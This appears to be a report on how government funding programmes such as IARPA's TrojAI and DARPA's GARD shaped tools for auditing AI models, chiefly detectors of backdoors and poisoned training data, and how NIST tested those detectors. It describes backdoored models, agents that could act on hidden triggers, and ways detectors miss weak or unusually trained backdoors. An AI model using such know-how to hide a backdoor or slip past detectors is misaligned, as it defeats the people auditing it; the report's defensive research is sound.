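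The hospital would be in much the same position if its vendor handed over the classifier's weights. The two agencies reasoned that modern datasets are too large to clean or monitor, and that many developers adapt models they find online. A supplier could also tamper with a model after training.

These are good reasons to inspect models, but someone also needs to inspect the data. The vendor has the archive and could remove poisoned scans before training if it had a tool to find them. Researchers had already developed methods for finding unusual clusters in a model's representations of its training data. The call left these methods out because TrojAI's teams would not have the data, and it ruled out searching for the data or the training logs.

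The teams therefore concentrated on weight analysis and trigger inversion, both of which start from a finished model. Reese and colleagues report only limited work on finding poisoned data.

Other terms in the call probably had similar effects, although the last two columns here are inferences:

| Term in TrojAI's call | Tools it favoured | Tools it made less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Software must return a probability without human help | Fully automatic detectors | Tools that help an expert to judge |
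| The programme supplies about 1,000 labelled models at first | Detectors that learn from many similar models | Detectors for a single unfamiliar model |
| Teams should publish their code under a permissive licence | Software that others can reuse | Products with secret methods |
| Funding lasts two years, and the second year depends on performance | Methods that show results quickly | Slower theoretical work |

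The final report gives some support to these inferences. Reese and colleagues list detection with little reference data, findings that people can interpret, and theory among the areas that still need work. But these problems are difficult, so the terms of the call may not be the main reason they remain unsolved.

A call's exclusions are not absolute. The call that banned human help still allowed teams to develop visualisations as supporting technology, and TrojAI's testers built a tool called FEUD, which turns a reconstructed trigger into a more recognisable picture. In a 2024 competition, people chose the correct trigger from eight options 45% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing. They recognised a clownfish 92% of the time but an apple only 3%. The competitors knew the 12 triggers in advance, so FEUD might do worse on a trigger that nobody has described.

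The call also warned that a large supply of labelled models could make the task unrealistically easy. One later stage it suggested would have supplied only three labelled models, all of them clean. In practice, weight analysis still relied on far more labelled models than a hospital could collect.

### Who could take part

Universities in the US and abroad, nonprofits, and companies of any size could apply. Federally funded research centres had to show that the private sector could not do the work. One of these centres, the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, joined TrojAI as a tester instead. IARPA's *TrojAI* lists Arm, Peraton, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute as the lead organisations of the funded teams.

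The call described expected support for 8 to 10 senior researchers for a fifth of their time, plus 16 to 20 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers a year, but did not state a budget in dollars. The senior researchers' time adds up to no more than two full-time posts, so junior researchers would have done most of the work.

### From detection to repair

TrojAI began as a two-year effort that its managers later expanded, according to IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024). In 2022 they added a second phase that covered more kinds of AI and the repair of models with backdoors. That October, Boston University announced in *IARPA TrojAI Phase 2* (2022) that its team would take part with SRI and Stony Brook University.

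Reese and colleagues credit the move towards repair partly to research outside the programme, including a 2022 paper by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues on undetectable backdoors. If no detector can find every backdoor, a repair that doesn't depend on detection becomes more attractive.

TrojAI held a repair test for image classifiers in June 2024 and one for language models in October. SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* reports that its four teams finished in December, about six months after the first test began and two months after the second. The short time may partly explain why repairs worked much less well on language models, although those models may simply be harder to repair.

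The call's six example stages included one on audio, but the programme never tested audio models. It did test models that detect malicious PDF files, which were not among the examples. These changes suggest that managers' decisions during a programme can matter as much as the call.

TrojAI also left out advanced reasoning models, language models with more than about seven billion parameters, and AI agents. Reese and colleagues warn that a backdoor in an agent could lead to harmful actions that nobody ordered. The hospital's X-ray classifier is therefore more like the models TrojAI tested than the hospital's report-writing assistant is, especially if the assistant uses tools to fetch old scans.

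IARPA's interests then shifted back to training data. Executive Gov (2025) reported in April that IARPA's Rick Muller wanted to know how skewed training might cause unintended behaviour in a language model. He also wanted models that could learn from classified data without leaking it.

### Programmes with other aims

Other funders started from different problems and got different tools:

| Programme | Size | Main aim | Output |
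|---|---|---|---|
| TrojAI (US) | 8–10 part-time senior researchers and 16–20 junior ones, as planned in 2019 | Find backdoors in finished models | Detectors, repair methods and public datasets |
| GARD (US) | "Multimillion-dollar" for one team | Defend models against deceptive inputs | A testbed and a better software library |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20 million | Make systems that learn from data demonstrably safe | University research |
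| Confiance.ai (France) | €45 million | Make AI trustworthy enough for industry | Methods and software for engineers |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund (UK) | £11 million | Develop new ways to assure AI | No tools announced in its July 2026 listing |
| PHAWM (UK) | £3.5 million | Let affected people audit AI | A free auditing tool |

DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) to protect models from adversarial examples. DARPA (2019) said that existing defences covered only specific attacks chosen in advance, and asked for broader ones. Intel says it led one team with Georgia Tech for four years.

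GARD's testbed, Armory, lets researchers test a defence against known attacks under different conditions. It runs on the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a library started by researchers outside GARD. DARPA (2021) describes GARD as working to make the library a standard, so here the funder improved an existing tool.

In March 2024, DARPA transferred technology from GARD to the Pentagon's digital and AI office (DefenseScoop, 2024). The transfer doesn't show whether anyone still uses the technology. DARPA later started SABER, a programme on the robustness of battlefield AI, and awarded BAE Systems $3.9 million in February 2026 (SAM Daily, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, 2026).

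The US National Science Foundation's 2023 call for work on safe learning-enabled systems gave researchers more freedom by letting them propose their own topics, but it excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a side effect of better performance on standard tasks. A project to raise the X-ray classifier's accuracy would probably not have qualified, but one to teach it to recognise scans unlike its training data might have.

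Confiance.ai, which ran from 2021 to 2024, gave industry more influence. Companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales supplied industrial problems and worked on them with French public laboratories, so the results are more likely to suit an engineer who builds a system than an outsider who audits it with limited access.

Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded programme, gave PHAWM its grant. The tool built with the grant does not require access to a model's weights, but it can't find a hidden backdoor.

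The UK government announced the AI Assurance Innovation Fund in September 2025. According to the *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, the fund is meant to pay for research, pilots and prototypes, with a focus on methods that can keep up with highly capable AI. Its £11 million would come to about £21,000 for each of the 524 assurance companies that the UK government counted. The fund could support a few promising tools, but it is unlikely to transform the market.

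Funders can also rule out some kinds of work by limiting the cost and length of projects. Innovate UK's 2026 competition *Frontier AI Benchmarking Datasets* accepted only projects that would cost £500,000 to £750,000 and last 6 to 12 months. A team could build a benchmark in that time but not check whether auditors still used it two years later.

### Whether anyone uses the tools

TrojAI's datasets have the clearest record of outside use. The programme's manager, Kristopher Reese, told SIGNAL Media that researchers from the Alan Turing Institute, which was not part of TrojAI, had used its data to develop a kind of firewall for models that learn by trial and error. He also said that TrojAI's teams and testers had published just over 150 papers.

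There is less evidence that companies or hospitals use the detectors. Reese hoped the work would lead to commercial antivirus software for AI and to an independent laboratory that tests models before governments buy them, but when interviewed he could not say whether any team would start a company. According to the final report, the programme also engaged outside researchers less than IARPA had hoped.

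### Did the funding change what researchers built?

TrojAI's call for proposals required software that inspects finished models, so its teams predictably produced some. This doesn't show what those researchers would have done without the money, which makes it easy to overstate the funder's influence.

Some researchers were already working in this direction when TrojAI's research began in 2020. Neural Cleanse, an early form of trigger inversion, already existed, and the call for proposals discusses methods of this kind. IARPA had published a draft of the call in December 2018 and asked industry for comments by 4 January (Intelligence Community News' *IARPA seeks industry input on TrojAI BAA*), so the agency may have taken its priorities partly from the people it later funded. Comparing the draft with the final call would show what changed after the comments, but not whether the comments caused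 the changes.

Companies' decisions also affect which audit tools are built. Reese and colleagues write that Meta's release of its LLaMA models in February 2023 allowed TrojAI to begin work on large language models, because researchers could obtain the weights. But researchers could already obtain the weights of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that the BigScience research collaboration released in 2022. LLaMA probably made the work easier and more relevant, but TrojAI's managers could have started earlier.

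To separate these explanations, a researcher could compare funded teams with similar teams that just missed out. TrojAI's selection process would suit this method, because a government panel ranked short concept papers and invited the best applicants to submit full proposals. Applicants just above and below the cut-off were probably alike. In an invented result, the share of their backdoor papers that dealt with inspecting finished models might be:

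| Applicants | Before the call | After the call | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the cut-off, funded | 20% | 70% | +50 points |
| Just below the cut-off, not funded | 20% | 55% | +35 points |

The comparison with unfunded applicants suggests that the money caused a rise of 15 points. The funded teams rose by 50 points in total, but the other applicants rose by 35 without the money.

TrojAI had only four lead teams, too few for this method to give a convincing result. If three of four funded teams took up model inspection and only one of four unfunded teams did, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 24% of the time. A convincing study would need to pool many funding calls, and agencies would have to release the scores of rejected applicants.

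The comparison could also miss part of the effect. Unfunded researchers can use TrojAI's public data, as the Turing Institute did, so the programme may change their work too. All applicants had also seen the call, and some may have taken up the subject because of it. To measure that wider influence, a researcher could compare topics that funders chose with similar topics they considered but dropped.

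The effect of Meta's release can be tested separately by checking when unfunded researchers began studying backdoors in large language models. If they also turned to the topic soon after February 2023, the release is a likely cause. If they were already studying such backdoors in GPT-2 and BLOOM, TrojAI's own schedule would better explain its late start.

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how scientists responded to targeted funding calls from the US National Institutes of Health. It found that it takes a lot of money to persuade a scientist to work on even a slightly different topic. If the same is true in AI, a targeted call mostly selects people who already want to do the work. But the cost may be lower in AI, where changing topic rarely requires a new laboratory.

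Reese and colleagues do not attempt such a comparison for TrojAI. The available evidence shows that the programme determined what its own teams had to deliver and gave other researchers free data, but not how much it changed the field as a whole.

### Public, company and philanthropic priorities

DARPA justifies public funding by arguing that companies neglect problems without an immediate commercial payoff. It makes this argument in *AI Forge* (2026), the research agenda for a programme it runs with the National Science Foundation and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The agenda has three themes: understanding how models work, keeping them under control, and protecting them from attack.

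The argument is only partly right, because AI companies do pay for some audit tools. Anthropic released Petri and Bloom for free, and OpenAI paid for engineers to check a coding benchmark. These companies need to know how their models behave and whether the tests they compete on are sound. They have less reason to build a scanner that helps customers find backdoors in the companies' products.

Companies also influence the public agenda. Eight leading AI companies and the AI chiefs of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies attended the January 2026 workshop that helped set AI Forge's priorities. The companies know which problems are hardest, but they also have an interest in which weaknesses outsiders learn to find. A list written mainly for national security could also easily omit the problems hospitals face.

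AI Forge covers agents, which TrojAI left out. One of its challenges is to determine why a system failed after a long series of actions, without access to the model's internals. Another is to keep a verifiable record of a system's components, including code and training data that other AI systems produced. Such tools could help a hospital whose assistant runs on a company's servers, because the hospital would see only the assistant's actions and outputs.

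Universities will lead the projects, and the programme intends to give them access to the largest models and the computing power to study them. This could remove a limit that TrojAI faced, but it would also make public research depend on companies' cooperation. If a company could withdraw access after an embarrassing result, researchers might avoid the questions most likely to produce one.

The programme plans to revise its challenges every six months, which should stop the agenda from going out of date as quickly as TrojAI's early focus on image classifiers did. But the priorities could change several times before a doctoral student finishes a thesis. DARPA said in its announcement of *AI Forge* (2026) that a nonprofit would run the forum that funds and manages the projects.

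Philanthropic funders can support work that has neither a customer nor a military use, and they can also steer public money. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, focuses its AI grants on the risks of advanced systems and helped pay for the National Science Foundation's safe-learning programme. This partnership gave university researchers more money for safety, but it also gave a private donor some influence over a public research programme. A study of how funders shape audit tools would therefore need to record who helped write each call for proposals as well as who funded it.

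## How publicly funded audit tools are themselves tested

Suppose the hospital's auditor runs one of TrojAI's detectors on the X-ray classifier and finds no backdoor. Either the classifier has none or the detector missed one. The auditor can judge which is more likely only if someone has tested the detector on many models already known to have or lack a backdoor, and counted its mistakes.

A detector's developers can test it themselves, but they have usually adjusted it until it worked on the models they had. A sequestered test is fairer because an independent body runs the detector on data that its developers never see. TrojAI ran tests like this from 2020 to 2024.

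### How TrojAI tested its detectors

The US standards institute NIST ran the tests in rounds, each with one kind of model. Reese and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. NIST and its partners trained a set of models and put backdoors in about half of them. They published some with the answers, hid others for the test, and in most rounds kept a second hidden set in reserve.
2. A team built a detector using the public models and packaged it in a single file with all the software it needed.
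3. NIST ran the package on each hidden model, inside a simulated computer with no network connection. The detector had to return the probability that the model had a backdoor.
4. NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The team could submit an improved version about 12 hours later.

NIST did not send the hidden models to the teams, because people could then have inspected them by hand, and the programme was meant to produce automatic tools. The drawback was that research code had to run unattended on someone else's machine, and fixing one bug could take several slow rounds of uploading.

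The programme produced 19,264 models in 27 rounds:

| Kind of model | Number |
|---|---|
| Smaller text models | 6,882 |
| Image classifiers | 6,790 |
| Cybersecurity models | 2,568 |
| Models that learn by trial and error | 1,912 |
| Object detectors | 918 |
| Large language models | 194 |

Only 1% were large language models, which take far more computing power to train. The April 2024 round had 12 hidden models, half of them with backdoors. Reese and colleagues also list 12 training models, but NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024* lists only two, both with backdoors, and refers teams to a public website for clean examples.

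Every detector was tested on the same unseen models. Because the teams had submitted working software, the testers could also run old detectors on new models long after a round had started.

### How the choice of score affected the detectors

TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. For each model, this takes the probability that the detector gave to the right answer and calculates minus its natural logarithm. The detector's score is the average, and lower is better. Here are four invented detectors, each tested on ten models:

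| Detector's answers | Models judged correctly | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | – | 0.69 |
| Always 99.9999% sure | 9 of 10 | 1.38 |
| The same answers, but never more than 99% sure | 9 of 10 | 0.47 |
| Always 60% sure | 10 of 10 | 0.51 |

One confident mistake made the second detector score worse than guessing. Capping its confidence improved its score enough to beat the detector that made no mistakes, without changing any of its verdicts. TrojAI's teams learned to do the same and spent a lot of time adjusting their detectors' probabilities.

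NIST later made ROC-AUC the main measure. It depends only on how a detector ranks the models, so the cautious detector in the last row would get a perfect 1.0. A detector that gave every clean model an 80% probability of being backdoored and every backdoored model 90% would also get 1.0, but a hospital that used it to reject any model above 50% would reject them all.

### Detectors that worked on only one round

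Testing on hidden models revealed detectors that had memorised the public ones. In the February 2021 round on image classifiers, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public models but poorly on the hidden ones. Its fifth submission met the round's target after improving on the hidden models, although it did worse on the public ones.

Repeated submissions could also have let teams work out details of the hidden models from their scores. The testers checked for this by running the detectors on the second hidden set. The detectors did about as well there as on the first, so this kind of overfitting does not seem to have been a problem.

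A harder problem was that the public and hidden models in a round came from the same process. To see whether detectors worked on other models, the testers took detectors from three rounds on image classifiers and ran each on models from the other two rounds. Detectors from Arm and the University of California, San Diego did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models with each round, so some of the specialisation was avoidable.

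NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, cautions that the scores apply only to the dataset tested and do not indicate a detector's general quality. In later rounds, NIST published fewer training models, sometimes just one clean and one backdoored, to encourage more general methods.

That helped, but Reese and colleagues still call overfitting a constant challenge. Many detectors coped with new model designs but were extremely sensitive to training settings that an attacker can choose, such as how long a model had trained. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) found that leading detectors often became less reliable when a model had learned its backdoor either more or less intensively than usual.

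### Weak backdoors and small samples

TrojAI's tests also favoured strong backdoors. In the April 2024 language-model round, NIST accepted a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Many attackers could succeed with a less reliable trigger. If adding a white square to scans made a model miss only 30% of collapsed lungs, it would still miss about 150 in every 500.

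NIST had kept the models it rejected, so the testers could try existing detectors on weaker backdoors in two of the rounds:

| | Question answering, August 2023 | Language models, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden models in the original test | 240 | 12 |
| Original backdoors | Scored above 0.75 out of 1 for producing the attacker's answer | Worked more than 95% of the time |
| Weak backdoors | Mostly scored 0.1 to 0.4 | Below 95% for every trigger, in 12 models |
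| Detectors tried | Every submission up to March 2024 | Each team's best |
| Change in ROC-AUC | Median fall of less than 0.05 | From a perfect 1.0 for the top four to about chance in the worst case |

The question-answering result is encouraging because most detectors performed almost as well even though the backdoors were much weaker. It is also more reliable because the round had more models and the testers included every submission.

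For the language models, the testers did further tests on detectors that had scored perfectly on 12 models. Some of these detectors had probably been lucky and would have scored a little lower on any new models, even ones with strong backdoors. Luck alone is unlikely to explain a fall from 1.0 to about 0.5. But if the testers used the original six clean models for comparison, a measured score of 0.5 is consistent with a true score anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8.

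The same caution applies to the perfect scores. A detector that finds all six of six backdoors could have a true detection rate as low as 61%, and one that flags none of six clean models could have a false-positive rate as high as 39%.

Multiple attempts make a lucky result more likely. A detector that judges 80% of models correctly has a 7% chance of getting all 12 right. A team that submitted ten such detectors would have about a 51% chance of at least one perfect result, if their mistakes were independent. The leaderboard's main table shows each team's best result, so a reader should also look at the full list of submissions.

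NIST has since published the hidden models from this round, according to the data record for NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* (2024). Anyone can now check the results, but a perfect score from a new detector would be weaker evidence that it works, because its developers could have tuned it on those models.

### How often an alarm is right

As noted earlier, backdoors seem to be much rarer in real use than in TrojAI's tests. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. If it scans 10,000 models:

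| Models with a backdoor | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (half) | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 100 (one in a hundred) | 90 | 495 | 15% |

The detector is equally good in both rows, and its ROC-AUC would be the same.

Measured rates lead to the same problem. Yan and colleagues ran three detectors on 140 text models from a TrojAI round, half of them with backdoors. The last column applies their results to a collection in which one model in 100 has a backdoor:

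| Detector | Backdoors caught | Clean models flagged | Alarms correct in the test | Alarms correct at one in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO (trigger inversion) | 81% | 4% | 95% | 17% |
| DBS (trigger inversion) | 69% | 17% | 80% | 4% |
| Meta Classifier (weight analysis) | 69% | 0% | 100% | 14–100% |

The Meta Classifier's range is wide because it was tested on only 70 clean models. It raised no false alarms on them, but that result is consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 4%, and at that rate only 14% of its alarms would be correct.

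A detector that catches 90% of backdoors would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% for 90% of its alarms to be correct at this base rate. Confirming this rate would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms. TrojAI's largest hidden test set had 504 models, about half of them clean, so none of the tests could have shown that a detector was this reliable.

A detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate is still useful. An alarm raises the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 15%, and a clean result lowers it to 0.1%. An alarm therefore gives the hospital reason to run a second test, but not to accuse the vendor. If a second detector with the same rates also raised an alarm, the chance would rise to 77%, provided the two detectors made mistakes independently. They might not, because a natural trojan could cause false alarms in both.

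### GARD's shared testbed

DARPA's GARD programme tested its tools more openly. Researchers can download its testbed, Armory, and repeat one another's results. DARPA's *GARD* explains that existing tests often used simple measures with little relevance to security, so DARPA built its tests around realistic scenarios. The programme also released a dataset for studying physical patches that fool object detectors, and a set of "test dummies" that represent common kinds of defence.

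A shared testbed makes it easy to compare a defended system with an undefended one. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* gives the word error rate, which is roughly the number of mistakes per 100 words, for a program that transcribes speech:

| Recordings | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10% | 13% |
| Kenansville attack, weaker setting | 11% | 17% |
| Kenansville attack, stronger setting | 27% | 36% |
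| Projected gradient descent | 46% | 53% |

The defence made transcription worse in all four cases, including when nobody was attacking. A developer who published only the last column could have hidden this.

Developers can tune a defence to the attacks in the testbed, so it is no substitute for adaptive attacks like those of Tramèr and colleagues. TrojAI's hidden models prevented such tuning, but outsiders could not examine those models until NIST released them. The two approaches work best together, with open tests during development and hidden ones at the end.

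### Trials with auditors

An accurate tool can also fail to help the person using it. AI agents have this problem too. In the auditing games of *AuditBench*, agents never used one helpful tool in two thirds of the runs where it was available.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, measured how a tool affected human auditors. They asked 71 students to find failures in an AI shopping assistant. Each student spent 12 minutes working alone and 12 minutes with a tool that suggested messages to try, pointed out possible failures and drafted the report. About half the students used the tool first, which limits the effect of practice on the comparison.

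| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 248 | 310 |
| Attempts that caused a failure | 11 | 51 |
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Average number of attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |

Both sessions were the same length, so the number of failures, 51 with the tool and 11 without it, is probably the most useful comparison for an auditor short of time. But the benefit was uneven. Thirty students had a higher success rate with the tool, six had a lower one, and the other 35 caused no failures in either session.

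Students often accepted the tool's verdicts and draft reports with little change, so its mistakes could easily end up in an audit's findings. Most had never done this kind of testing, so an expert might gain less from the tool. The researchers did not plant any failures, so nobody knows how many the students missed.

Many other trials ask users what they think of a tool. RAi UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025) describes one from a publicly funded project. Managers at the software company Kainos used a set of cards with questions about responsible innovation, answered a weekly survey for eight weeks, and were generally positive. In the trial of *WeAudit* (2025), a tool for auditing image generators, users often noticed harms only when they compared sets of pictures, and several professionals said they would consider adding the comparison feature to their own systems.

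This feedback helps developers improve a tool, but it can't show whether the AI systems became safer. To find that out, Kainos would have to compare projects that used the cards with similar projects that didn't.

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) reviewed 37 publications that evaluated 27 responsible AI tools. Most of these publications tested whether people could use the tool, not whether it changed how they built AI.

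### What adoption figures can show

*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) catalogued 390 tools that people use or could use for AI audits. The OECD's wider catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI had 939 entries in July 2025, but RAi UK found little evidence that any of them were widely used.

Few developers publish how many people use their tools, so researchers rely on indirect signs. Of the 27 tools that Berman and colleagues examined, 13 had more than 20 academic citations, eight had more than 40 copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, and eight had some record of use in industry. They found no evidence of use for seven. They had tried to choose widely adopted tools, so the share with no evidence of use may be higher across the field.

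These signs can mislead in both directions. A paper may cite a tool only to criticise it. The developers of GARD's original testbed reworked it for general use as *armory-library*, and a notice on the old version directs outside users there. But the old code looks abandoned because, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms, nobody had changed it for more than two years.

Even an accurate count of users would show only that auditors chose a tool. They might choose it because a regulator recommends it or because it is free. A popular detector with a high false-positive rate could make many audits worse.

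### Testing whether a tool improves real audits

None of these tests and trials measured whether a tool improved real audits. The student trial came closest, because it counted failures found with and without the tool, but it took place in a classroom.

The most convincing evidence would come from a randomised trial with working auditors. A funder could prepare copies of a hospital system and plant a fault, such as the swapped thresholds, in only some of them. Researchers would randomly choose which auditors got the tool, then count the faults found, the false alarms and the hours spent. In real audits, they could also check a year later whether the vendor had fixed what the auditor reported.

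A trial of whether an audit tool helps auditors find planted faults would have to be large. Suppose auditors find the planted fault 40% of the time without the tool and 60% of the time with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the trial would need about 95 audits of faulty systems in each group, plus some audits of systems without faults to measure false alarms. The trial would need fewer auditors if each one examined several systems, some with the tool and some without.

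Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education, where a US government clearinghouse reviews the evidence on which teaching methods work. A similar body for audit tools could pool the results of small trials, provided researchers used the same measures and published their failures too.
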